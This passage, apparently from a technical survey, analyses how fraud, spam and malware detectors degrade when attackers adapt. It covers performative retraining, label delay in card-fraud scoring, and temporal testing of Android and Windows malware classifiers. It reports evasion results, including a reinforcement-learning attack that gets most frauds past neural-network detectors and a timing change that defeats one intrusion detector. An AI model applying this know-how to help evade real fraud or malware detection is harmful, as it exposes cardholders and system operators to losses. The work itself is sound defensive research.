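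Real inputs have many features, and attackers can change them in many ways. Hardt and colleagues proved that the defender still only has to choose one threshold if the effort of changing inputs is "separable". In the simplest case, every input has a difficulty score, and changing one input into another takes effort equal to the difference in scores, or none if the new input's score is lower. The defender can then rank inputs by difficulty, try the possible thresholds on past examples, and keep the one that makes the fewest errors after attackers respond.

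*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this unrealistic, because it means that for any two inputs, changing one into the other must take no effort in at least one direction. Translating a scam between English and Spanish, for example, takes work in either direction. For more general measures of effort, Hardt and colleagues proved that even finding a detector close to the best one is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to exist for every case.

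They also tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They assumed that removing a web address would cost a spammer ten times as much as adding words, relative to the usual variation in each feature, and admitted that such values were rather arbitrary. The simulated spammers' costs differed somewhat from these estimates, but the method still beat a standard classifier, even when the spammers changed their reviews only a little. Rough cost estimates can be useful, at least against simulated spammers.

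### Retraining until the model stops changing

Many defenders simply retrain on recent data instead of calculating the attacker's reply. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this leads to a resting point. They write *D(θ)* for the distribution of inputs that results from using a model with parameters *θ*. A model is stable if it is the best model for the inputs that its own use brings about:

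$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Here *ℓ* is the loss, which is higher when the model does worse on an example *Z*, and the formula gives the parameters with the lowest average loss. Retraining a stable model on the latest data returns the same model.

Whether retraining settles can depend on how strongly spammers react to the filter. Suppose a filter gives weight *w* to web links as a sign of spam. The higher the weight, the less spammers use links, so the best weight for the next month is 3 − *kw*, where *k* measures how strongly spammers react. The first filter learns from mail sent before it existed and sets the weight at 3. If *k* is 0.5, monthly retraining then gives 1.5, 2.25, 1.88 and so on, settling at 2. If *k* is 1, the weight alternates between 3 and 0 forever. If *k* is above 1, the swings grow until something outside the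 example limits them.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this. Retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the inputs can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The strong convexity *γ* measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point. When it is high, the data pin down the best model firmly.
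- The smoothness constant *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the inputs change. When it is low, a shift in the inputs can't pull the best model very far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ/γ*. In the web-link example with squared-error loss, this ratio is exactly *k*.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining can fail if any one of the three conditions is missing, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, gives no guarantee for such cases. But failure isn't certain. They simulated a bank that scored 18,357 loan applicants, who could adjust three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the features were hard to adjust and failed when they were easy to adjust. In a variant where the bank took only one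 small training step per round, every setting they tried was beyond the limit within which the matching theorem guarantees settling, but some still settled.

A stable detector is not necessarily the best one. Retraining fits the detector to the current inputs, while the Stackelberg solution also accounts for how a different detector would change them. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the stable detector and the Stackelberg solution are close when the inputs respond only weakly to the detector. Finding the Stackelberg solution directly is computationally intractable in general, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes, so a stable detector may be the more practical goal.

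*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theorem to data that change partly because of the model and partly for outside reasons. If at least a share *α* of the data is always independent of the model, the condition relaxes to *ε* < *γ*/((1 − *α*)*β*). In the web-link example with *k* = 1, if half the spam came from people who never react, the effective *k* would be 0.5 and the weights would settle. But outside changes can also move the stable point. If links became more common in spam for some other reason and the 3 in the formula rose to 4, the stable weight would rise from 2 to 2.67, and the detector would be out of date until retraining brought it to the new weight.

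### Memory and random decisions

In the web-link example, each new model learns only from the latest round, so the weights cycle for much the same reason as the filter's payoff did in the 2004 experiment. Perdomo and colleagues give an extreme case in which the whole population switches behaviour when one parameter crosses ½. Retraining then makes the parameter alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

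Keeping old data can stop the cycle. With *k* = 1 again, the best weight is 3 for the original mail and 0 for the first month's mail, so a filter trained equally on both uses 1.5. Spammers respond with mail for which 1.5 is also the best weight, and the weight stops changing. Even with *k* = 1.5, where retraining on the latest month alone makes the swings grow, the weight settles at 1.2 within a few rounds if the filter trains on all past months. But each new month makes up a smaller part of the training data, so the filter learns new tactics more and more slowly.

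In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) retrain a classifier repeatedly. In each round, they predict how attackers would evade the current classifier and add those evasions to the training data, keeping the earlier ones. If the process converges, it has minimised an upper bound on the defender's loss against attackers who evade it as predicted.

Defenders can also make some decisions at random. A defender who can run only one check on each input could toss a coin to choose which one, and catch half of all attacks whichever tactic the attacker uses. This works even if the attacker knows the odds.

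Random decisions can also replace a sharp threshold with a gradual one. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* extends the game to classifiers that accept each input with a published probability. In the example with the threshold of 60, the detector could flag nothing below 50 and everything from 60 up, with the chance of a flag rising by 10 percentage points for each point in between. An attacker who lowers a score by one point then gains at most 1 in expected payoff from the lower chance of a flag and loses 1 by making the change, so nobody benefits from moving. The detector still catches every attacker who starts at 60 or more. If innocent people's scores are spread evenly between 50 and 60, it flags half of them, while a fixed threshold of 50 would flag them all.

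Random decisions fail if attackers can try again without penalty. Suppose getting through is worth 10 to an attacker. An attacker who drops from 60 to 55 gives up 5 and has a 50% chance of getting through on one try, but three tries raise the chance to 87.5%, for an expected gain of 8.75. Lowd and Meek raised a similar objection to random answers. Random decisions are more useful when the attacker loses something with each failure, such as an account or a stolen card.

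### What real attackers do differently

New tactics are the most serious problem for these models. Perdomo and colleagues assume that a given model always produces the same distribution of inputs, but attackers learn and invent, so an unchanged detector can face different attacks a year later. A stable point holds only for the responses attackers already know, and data from past rounds can't show which tactics they will invent next.

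The defender also has to guess how hard it is for attackers to change their messages. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate this from the newest part of their training mail, but changing the setting for it made almost no difference to performance on that mail. They concluded that even the newest training mail was too different from the later mail they used to test the filters. In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, Li and Vorobeychik showed that common models make evasion look too hard, because they overlook easy substitutions such as "cash" for "money" or a deliberate misspelling.

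A wrong guess about attackers' costs can leave the defender worse off than doing nothing. Suppose the defender in the threshold example lowers the threshold from 60 to 50, believing that each point costs attackers 1, when it really costs 0.5. Attackers who start between 60 and 70 can still get under the threshold. The move does catch those who start between 70 and 80, who would have escaped at 60, but it misses its intended targets and still flags the extra innocent people.

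 If few attackers start between 70 and 80, the extra false positives can outweigh the gain.

Finally, there are many attackers who want different things. If getting through were worth 30 to some of them, the defender would have to lower the threshold from 60 to 30 to stop them all, and might do better to let a few through. Li and Vorobeychik treat each malicious example as coming from a separate attacker with a limited budget for changes and test messages, then group similar attackers to keep the calculation manageable.

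Having many attackers can also help the game settle. If they notice a new detector at different times, the inputs shift gradually, as seems to have happened after SpamAssassin released the rule that was still working eight months later. Shared tools have the opposite effect, because when the seller of a popular evasion tool updates it, all its customers can change tactics at once.

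## Payment fraud: scoring a model before the losses are known

In the retraining models above, the defender knows which recent inputs were malicious when it retrains. A company that screens card payments often waits weeks to find out which were fraudulent, and for some payments it never finds out.

### One payment, from score to dispute

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy a €200 phone online. A fraud model scores the payment within about a second, using details such as the amount, the shop and the cardholder's usual spending. Companies typically approve low scores, refuse high ones and send those in between to an analyst. This payment scores low, so the company approves it and the shop sends the phone.

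A payment counts as honest until someone disputes it. The card's owner may notice a fraudulent payment on a statement and ask for the money back, which is called a chargeback. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) puts the usual wait for a chargeback request at nearly a month. Some owners never notice the fraud, and others dispute payments that were not fraudulent, so some payments are still mislabeled after the wait.

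*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how long it took to block cards after their first fraud in a real system. Only 1% of the cards were blocked within an hour, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. A thief knows within seconds whether a payment went through. About 78% of the accounts had at least two more payments within a day of the first fraud.

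If the model had refused the phone purchase, there would have been no loss or dispute, and the company would not know whether it had stopped a thief or turned away the card's real owner. A few honest customers call to complain, but many just use another card. The company therefore gets labels mainly for the payments it approved, and it trains the next model on those labels.

### How measured recall can hide a decline

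Suppose a model blocks 900 frauds in a month and lets 100 through, and card owners have reported 60 of those 100 so far. Then fraudsters find a new tactic, perhaps small charges that owners tend to overlook. The next month 300 frauds get through, but owners have again reported only 60.

| | Frauds blocked | Frauds let through | Reported so far | Measured recall | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
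| Before the new tactic | 900 | 100 | 60 | 93.75% | 90% |
| After the new tactic | 900 | 300 | 60 | 93.75% | 75% |

Measured recall is 900/960 (about 94%) in both months because the company can count only the frauds it knows about. True recall falls from 900/1,000 (90%) to 900/1,200 (75%). Comparing the two months after equal waits, say 30 days each, would not help, because owners report the new tactic more slowly. If they eventually report all 300 frauds the model missed, measured recall will fall to 75%, but by then fraudsters may have used the tactic for weeks. If owners never notice most of the charges, measured recall will stay too high.

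The example also assumes that the company knows it blocked 900 frauds. It might instead have refused 1,000 payments, 100 of them honest, and counted them all as fraud. Counting the honest payments as fraud would raise measured recall to 94.3%.

### Checking a random sample

One remedy is to let through a small random share of the payments that the model would refuse and wait to see which turn out to be fraudulent. If the company lets through 20 of the 1,000, about 18 will be fraudulent. The average fraudulent card payment in Europe was €76 in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. At that average, the test would cost about €1,370. The result would also be imprecise. If 18 of the 20 were fraudulent, the true share among all refused payments could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%.

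This test corrects the number of frauds blocked, but it does not find the frauds that the model approved. To find them without waiting for disputes, investigators have to check a random sample of approved payments, for example by calling the card owners. If the company approved 100,000 payments in each month, 1,000 checks would find about one fraud before the new tactic and three after it, a difference that could easily be chance. With 10,000 checks, the numbers would be about 10 and 30, which is a clear warning but takes ten times the work.

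Deng (2026) proved in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* that old labels alone cannot guarantee that current fraud is below a given limit. The proof compares two situations with identical payments, scores and labels up to now. In one, all the payments that the model has just approved are honest, and in the other they are all frauds. The company has the same information in both and makes the same decisions, so no guarantee can hold in both. To get a guarantee, the company has to assume something about how fast fraud can change.

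Deng's method states that assumption openly. The company may approve a group of payments automatically, such as all those below a certain score, only if

$$U + L \cdot A \le \alpha$$

Here *U* is a cautious upper estimate of the group's fraud rate from random checks, *A* is the average age of those checks, *L* is how fast the company assumes the rate could rise, and *α* is the highest rate it will accept. Suppose the limit is 1%, the checks are five weeks old on average and the rate could rise by 0.1 percentage points a week. The upper estimate then has to be 0.5% or less. For a single test at 95% confidence, that takes about 600 checks without one fraud, compared with about 300 if the rate could not rise at all. (Deng's full method tests many groups repeatedly, so it needs more.)

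In simulations on three public datasets, one of them of bitcoin transactions, the model could decide 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of cases alone. Staff still had to review 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1% of all cases, because they also checked a random sample of the cases the model could decide. By subtraction, these checks covered 8.5%, 13.4% and 24.4% of all cases, which was more than half of the staff's work in the third dataset. The results also assume a constant fraud rate, and that assumption would fail if fraudsters adapted.

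### Learning with stolen cards

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually test many altered versions of a picture, and only the final version counts as the attack. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) points out that payment fraudsters can't practice this way, because each probe is a real payment with a stolen card. The payment either makes money or fails and may get the card blocked. From the first payment on, the fraudster has to choose between repeating what has worked and trying something that might work better.

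Fraudsters also know less about the input than image attackers, who have the whole image. A fraudster usually doesn't know the card's spending history or what other customers have recently bought at the same terminal, and fraud models use both. Image attackers try to keep their changes too small for people to notice, but a fraudulent payment can look odd as long as it gets past the model, because investigators see only the few payments that the model scores as most suspicious.

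Lunghi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to build an attack for these conditions. The program starts with no payment data. For each payment, it receives the details the fraudster knows and sets those the fraudster controls, such as the amount. It scores 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if not, and gradually shifts towards choices that have worked.

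The researchers tested it against a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and a neural network. Each detector also used a rule to reject payments with extreme values. For comparison, the researchers simulated a "mimicry" attacker who had at least 1,000 genuine past payments and imitated their general pattern.

The table shows two of their tests. In the test on simulated payments, the fraudster did not know the history of the card or the terminal. The other test used real payments by European cardholders in 2013, and the fraudster controlled a quarter of the measurements, knew another quarter and did not know the rest. The last three columns give the share of fraudulent payments that went through.

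| Payments and detector | Recall on ordinary fraud | FRAUD-RLA, first 300 | FRAUD-RLA, first 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, random forest | 82% | 24% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated, neural network | 81% | 80% | 97% | 33% |
| Real, random forest | 91% | 46% | 64% | 34% |
| Real, neural network | 90% | 88% | 96% | 26% |

The random forest and the neural network had almost the same recall on the ordinary test, but the neural network did far worse under attack. The gap was even wider on an artificial dataset where both had caught practically every ordinary fraud. With the same limits on the fraudster's control and knowledge as in the test on real payments, 3% of FRAUD-RLA's payments got past the random forest and 96% got past the neural network.

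Lunghi and colleagues call FRAUD-RLA the most effective attack on card fraud detectors, but their results support this mainly when the fraudster cannot control many of the measurements. When the fraudster controlled all of them, mimicry got 99% of the real payments past the random forest and FRAUD-RLA got 91%. Against the random forest on simulated payments, 15% of FRAUD-RLA's first 300 attempts succeeded, while mimicry averaged 86%. If the fraudster lost a card with every refusal, those 300 FRAUD-RLA attempts would lose 255 cards and produce 45 successful payments.

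The tests did not limit how often a fraudster could pay and left out features such as the type of shop. The researchers say the attack is not ready for use against a real system. The detectors also stayed the same for all 4,000 payments, which is somewhat realistic because a fraudster could make many of those payments before the first dispute arrives.

### Adjusting the model as labels arrive

In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) describe a system for combining the scores of several existing detectors. It adds up the scores with a weight for each detector and turns the total into a probability of fraud. Whenever the company learns the truth about an order, the system updates the weights:

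$$\mathbf{w}_t = \mathbf{w}_{t-1} + a\,\mathbf{K}_t\,(z_t - y_t)$$

The outcome *z<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest order, and *y<sub>t</sub>* is the predicted probability of fraud. If the system predicted 0.2 and the order was fraudulent, the error is 0.8, and detectors that gave the order a high score will generally gain weight. The size of each correction is set by **K**<sub>t</sub>, which comes from an extended Kalman filter and makes larger corrections when the current weights are less certain. Setting *a* above 1 gives new orders more influence, so old patterns lose influence faster.

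To make gaming harder, FraudFox gives extra influence to orders near its decision boundary. The boundary depends on an order's price *v*, the profit margin *m*, the share of the price lost to a missed fraud *d*, the cost of an investigation *c*, and the cost of annoying an honest customer *f*. The system passes an order if its probability of fraud is below

$$\frac{c + f + vm}{v(m+d) + f}$$

Suppose the margin is 10%, a missed fraud loses 90% of the price, an investigation costs $5 and annoying a customer costs $20. The system would then investigate a $50 order when its probability of fraud reached 43%, and a $500 order at 14%. Butler and colleagues expect that fraudsters who probe the system will end up just below this boundary. They therefore multiply the influence of each labelled order by *βe*<sup>−*αD*</sup>, where *D* is its distance from the boundary. If *α* and *β* are both 1, an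 order on the boundary keeps its full influence, and an order three units away keeps 5% of it. A cluster of frauds just below the boundary will then change the model's weights quickly.

Amazon, where all three researchers work, uses FraudFox in production. The paper includes a graph showing that fraud losses fell after FraudFox was introduced, but gives no figure for the savings. The only other test used synthetic data with two detectors, one nearly perfect and one nearly useless, that suddenly swapped roles. A system with fixed weights kept making large errors, while FraudFox recovered, and recovered faster when it forgot old data. Nobody in this test was trying to evade FraudFox, so there is no published evidence on how well the extra influence near the boundary works. FraudFox still has to wait for labels, and changing the weights won't help against a tactic that none of its detectors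 can recognise.

### A static model and a retrained one on real payments

*SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) compared a static model with a regularly retrained one on payments from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. The test covered nine weeks and 16,140 payments, 813 of them confirmed frauds. All the payments had passed Coinbase's existing checks, so the test excluded fraud that those checks stopped. The researchers kept every confirmed fraud but only a sample of the honest payments, so fraud was more common in the data than in normal traffic.

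Both models used CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees. The researchers trained one model once, on earlier data, and retrained the other every month. To imitate label delay, they waited two weeks before using any outcome from the test period.

They also tested their own system, SR-Fraud, in which a language model reads an account's recent payments and rates the new one from 1 to 5. The system normally blocks payments rated 4 or 5. Once a week, a language model reviews past mistakes and suggests rules for blocking some payments rated 3 and releasing some rated 4. An ordinary program accepts a rule only if enough past outcomes support it.

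In real use, the company would not know whether blocked payments were fraudulent, so SR-Fraud uses the outcomes of similar payments rated 3 to estimate which payments rated 4 are safe to release. The blocks in this test were hypothetical, so the researchers could check the method against the true outcomes. If SR-Fraud had used those outcomes instead of estimates, recall would have been 2.7 points higher. The rules have the same problem, because once a rule blocks all payments of a certain kind, the company can no longer see whether such payments are still fraudulent.

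The researchers published only differences from the static model, in percentage points. In the table, each system blocks the same number of payments, 982.

| | Precision | Recall | Recall by value of fraud | Recall in the week-8 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained monthly | +3.8 | +4.6 | +5.4 | +10.2 |
| SR-Fraud | +6.8 | +8.2 | +7.3 | +34.5 |

The retrained model caught about 37 more frauds than the static one. Of these, 21 came from a single attack in week 8, when fraudsters made 206 coordinated low-value payments. SR-Fraud caught about 71 more frauds than the static model in that attack but only about 67 more overall, so it caught slightly fewer outside it. None of SR-Fraud's advantages over the retrained model was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall ran from −2.8 to +10.4 points.

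Still, SR-Fraud's performance in week 8 is interesting because no labels from that attack arrived before the test ended. It did nearly as well that week without its weekly rules, so the language model must have detected most of the attack from the accounts' recent activity. Comparing an account with its own past may catch some new tactics before anyone reports them, but one attack is not much evidence.

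The gain from monthly retraining doesn't measure how much the static model had declined, because the retrained model also learned from more data. Retraining did not help with the 55 high-value frauds, of which the retrained model caught one fewer than the static model. The fraudsters in the data had never faced SR-Fraud, so the test could not show how they would respond to it.

Upgrading the language model that rated the payments could reduce recall by more than monthly retraining restored. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the newer Sonnet 5, recall without the weekly rules fell by about 22 points.

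### When fraud moves to another channel

Fraudsters can also respond to a new control by moving to a different kind of payment, a response called displacement. Chip cards are the best-known example. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic strip, but it gives no protection when someone types a stolen card number into a website. In December 2016, Cordray (2016), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, predicted that chip cards would push American fraud from shops to remote payments, as they had in other countries.

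The US figures fit that prediction. The Federal Reserve (2018) reported that chip payments rose from 3.2% of the value of in-person card payments in 2015 to 26.4% in 2016, while losses from counterfeit cards fell from $3 billion to $2.6 billion. The ABA Banking Journal (2018), drawing on the same research, reported that fraud in remote card payments rose by more than 3 cents per $100 spent, to 15.45 cents. The fraud rate for all card payments hardly changed, from 13.55 to 13.46 cents. This looks like displacement, although two years of data cannot rule out other causes, such as more stolen card numbers for sale.

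For a bank's online fraud model, such a shift is drift that attackers cause, but it is not adversarial drift in the strict sense, because the attackers are responding to the chip rather than to the model. Even if no fraudster has studied the model, it may start missing more fraud because of a change in shops.

Since 2020, Europe has required strong customer authentication for many electronic payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two ways, such as with a password and a code on their phone. Remote payments made up about 28% of card spending in 2024 but 83% of the value of card fraud, according to the EBA and ECB. Within the European Economic Area (EEA), card payments without strong authentication had twice the fraud rate of those with it. When the recipient was outside the EEA, where the rules may not apply, the card fraud rate was about 17 times the domestic rate. The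 lack of strong authentication cannot fully explain this difference, because payments to recipients outside the EEA had higher fraud rates even with it.

Some payments are exempt, including remote payments that a provider's own risk analysis rates as low-risk. Card payments with this exemption had a fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2024, close to the 0.091% for all remote card payments. Fraudsters may be making their payments look safe enough to qualify, as the EBA and ECB suggest for exemptions in general, or the risk analysis may be weak. We can't tell which from these figures.

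Fraudsters also seem to be getting around authentication by tricking customers into making the payment themselves. This deception accounted for 65% of the value of bank transfer fraud in 2023 and 74% in 2024, while total transfer fraud grew by 24% to €2.5 billion. Losses from deceived customers therefore rose from about €1.3 billion to about €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. EBA (2025) described this as fraudsters adapting. But the data start in 2022, after the rules came in, so we can't tell from them how much of this fraud would have happened without the rules.

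Figures like these cannot show how well any one detector works, because they combine many banks and different controls and count only the frauds that succeeded. Suppose fraudsters make 1,000 attempts against a bank and its model stops 80% of them, so 200 get through. The next year they make 2,000 attempts and the model stops 90%, so 200 get through again. The fraud statistics stay the same, although the share of attempts the model misses has halved from 20% to 10%.

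## Malware detection: testing a classifier only on what came after it

Malware provides better evidence of how detectors lose accuracy than payment fraud does, because researchers can keep an archive of dated files. They can train a classifier on one year's files, run it unchanged on later years' files and track its score month by month. For a long time, however, most researchers shuffled the whole archive and tested on a random part of it.

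### How a random split uses the future

The usual method, ten-fold cross-validation, divides the files at random into ten parts. Researchers train on nine parts, test on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. Suppose an archive covers 2014 to 2016, and a new malware family (a group of closely related programs) appears in November 2016 with 100 files. On average, 90 of them end up in the training data, and the classifier only has to recognise that the other ten are similar. A classifier released at the end of 2015 would have had no examples of this family.

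Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured how much this helps. They used 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. For the labels they relied on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products. An app counted as malicious if at least four products flagged it and harmless if none did, and they left out the apps in between. They tested DREBIN, which adds up weighted features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid, which looks at which functions in an app call which others. The score was F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* and is low if either is low:

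$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83 when the training and test apps were split at random. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. Most of the loss was in recall, which averaged 48% for DREBIN and 20% for MaMaDroid. DREBIN did better, at 0.76, in a test on past malware.

Pendlebury and colleagues proposed three rules for a fair test:

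- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- Harmless and malicious test files must come from the same period. Otherwise the classifier may learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by functions that Android added recently.
- The share of malware in the test must be realistic. Estimates for Android ran from 6% to 18.8%.

The share of malware in a test set affects F1 because precision depends on it. A detector with 80% recall and a 2% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.81 if a tenth of the test files are malicious and 0.89 if nine tenths are. MaMaDroid's published F1 of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

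### Area under time

To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time (AUT):

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\left(\frac{s_1 + s_N}{2} + s_2 + s_3 + \dots + s_{N-1}\right)$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. The first and last months count half as much as the others, which gives the same result as averaging the scores for each pair of neighbouring months and then averaging those averages. The table applies the formula to three invented detectors.

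| Detector | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

For detector A, the pairs average 0.89, 0.87, 0.85 and 0.83, so its AUT is 0.86. All three detectors look equally good in the first month, and AUT shows that B declined much faster than A. But C has the same AUT as A even though its performance has just collapsed, so an operator still needs the monthly scores to know how a detector is doing now.

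### How far the scores fell

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in an extended version of *TESSERACT*, tracked DREBIN's performance over four years, using 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. They also tested DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features. Both classifiers trained only on apps from 2014. In random splits, DREBIN scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. The table shows the AUT of their F1 scores in selected three-month periods after training.

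| Months after training | DREBIN | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10–12 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 25–27 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 34–36 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In the first two years the neural network seemed to age better, as it had in the 2018 study. Over all four years the two models were practically level, at 0.50 and 0.49. The scores also recovered between the third and fourth years. Nobody had retrained either model, so the apps must have become easier to classify for a while.

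These are old detectors and old apps. A newer Android benchmark, described by Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, has more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four standard classifiers on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the last month of each year for testing. The best of the four on that first test, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, gave these results:

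| Test apps | F1 | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 0.97 | 98.3% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 0.59 | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 0.47 | 35.9% | 1.3% |

The starting score is somewhat inflated because the model had trained on apps from most of 2014 before it was tested on apps from December 2013. Haque and colleagues also aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious apps, which raises F1. Recall does not depend on that ratio, and it fell by almost two thirds. However, the later results varied widely from year to year, and few operators would leave a model unchanged for a decade.

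A recently trained detector can do well for a few months. For *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) collected 3.2 million files, mostly Windows programs, over 64 weeks in 2023 and 2024. They used the first 52 weeks for training and the last 12 for testing. According to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), the detector released with the dataset catches 94.48% of the malicious test files at a 1% false positive rate. It does substantially worse on a separate "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that none of VirusTotal's roughly 70 antivirus products detected at first.

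### Declines that no opponent caused

Some of the decline may come from ordinary changes in software rather than from attackers. *Optimized Deep Learning Models for Malware Detection under Concept Drift* (2023) points out that a major update to a system's programming interfaces can change harmless and malicious files in the same way.

Researchers' choices about which data to include can also produce a decline. When Kan and colleagues tested a Windows detector on files from 2017 and 2018, its score fell after January 2018, but the dataset's creators had deliberately included more evasive malware in the 2018 part. The Windows detector still declined much less than the Android ones, with an AUT of 0.80 over 21 months, and a detector for malicious PDF files reached 0.97 over ten weeks. Kan and colleagues thought this was probably because Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.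 If so, the platform would explain much of the difference, since Windows malware writers also have good reason to evade detection. But the test may have left out the malware that evaded detection best, because a Windows file counted as malicious only if at least 40 antivirus products flagged it.

*Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that both follow the three rules. All five detectors tested scored higher on one than on the other, even for the same years. In the easier dataset, an app counted as malicious only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it, compared with four in the harder one. The datasets also drew on different app markets and dated their apps differently.

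The harder dataset is evidently the one Kan and colleagues used, since it has the same size and covers the same period. Each app's date comes from a timestamp inside the file, which attackers can easily change and which Android's developer tools have removed by default since 2016. Pendlebury and colleagues had checked 25,000 of their apps, all from before 2017, and found that the timestamps agreed with VirusTotal's records. The dates behind the later scores are less certain. The archive the apps come from also changes. Chow and colleagues drew new samples for the same years from the archive as it stood in 2019 and as it stood in 2025. In the samples from the 2025 version, more of the malware from 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014.

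Labels can also hide evasion, because a malicious app that no antivirus product ever flags counts as harmless in these datasets. The most successful evasion therefore does not lower measured recall.

### Evidence that would point to attackers

In the Android studies, detectors missed far more malware over time, while LAMDA's false positive rate fell. This fits Sethi and Kantardzic's first sign of adversarial drift, which is that only the malicious inputs change. It is weak evidence, because a new criminal group with its own software would have the same effect without studying any detector. Three other comparisons would be more informative.

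Timing is one way to tell whether attackers are responding to a detector. If they are, its recall should start to fall only after its release. The SpamAssassin developer made a simple comparison of this kind, using figures for one rule from before and after its release.

Another method is to compare products. Suppose products A and B each catch 90% of new malware, and then only A's maker releases a new model, which also starts at 90%. Three months later, A catches 70% and B catches 85%. Changes that affect both products equally can explain 5 points of A's 20-point decline. The other 15 need an explanation specific to A. Attackers may have studied its new model, or the model may have aged faster for other reasons. This comparison would miss attackers who adapt to many products at once, as AVCheck's customers could.

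Adaptation to a detector should mostly change the features it measures. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, a trojan that obscures its manifest, the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. DREBIN takes many of its features from that file, but many other tools read it too, so the trick need not be a response to any particular detector.

*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) compares the rules that a classifier learns from a family's samples at different times. This method detected drift in six families with 92.08% accuracy. Such rules could show which features changed, but explaining why they changed would also require a record of what the deployed detectors measured at the time. LAMDA and EMBER2024 record when files appeared but not when antivirus makers updated their products.

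EMBER2024 comes closer to testing the effect of evasion. Its challenge files date from the same 64 weeks as the rest of the dataset, so the passage of time cannot explain why the detector does worse on them. All of these files initially escaped the antivirus products, and whatever helped them escape also seems to work against a model the malware writers had never seen. Some may have escaped just because they were unusual. Researchers could use VirusTotal's reports on these files, which list each product's verdict, to compare products.

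### Whetstones: a laboratory contest

In a laboratory, researchers can change the detector and see how the attacker responds. For *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) built both. The attacker is a program that has already broken into a Linux machine, where it explores the system, steals files and tries to survive. The detector monitors which programs start and which connections they open. One layer, a small language model trained on normal activity, flags improbable events.

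Another layer measures how regular a program's actions are by dividing the standard deviation of the time gaps between them by the average gap. A program that acts exactly every ten seconds scores 0. Normal programs work in bursts with long pauses, and about 95% of them score above 1.5. The detector flags any program that scores below 1.5.

Luo reports that the system detects about 93% of the attacker's activity and calls this a floor that "holds regardless of attacker adaptation". The figure is the share of events from one attacker, which Luo also built, that the detector flagged. It stayed at 93% or 94% through four versions of the detector, but a floor would have to hold for different attackers. Luo's tests of the separate layers also undermine the claim:

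| Layers in use | Attacker's events flagged | Normal events flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All | 93.0% | 24.7% |
| All except timing | 73.9% | 21.5% |
| Timing only | 89.7% | 9.3% |
| Language model only | 0.4% | 2.4% |

Luo attributes the floor to the language model, because it learns normal behaviour instead of particular attacks. But on its own, that model caught almost nothing. Most of the detection came from the timing layer, and another of Luo's experiments shows how to evade it. The attacker kept the same average gap of 7.5 seconds but varied the gaps more, which raised its score above 1.5. The language model then flagged about 9% of the attacker's actions, against 2.7% of normal events. Over 150 actions, that difference was far too large to be due to chance, but Luo calculates that a reliable test needs about 240 events, and a slow attacker may not produce that many in the period the detector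 examines.
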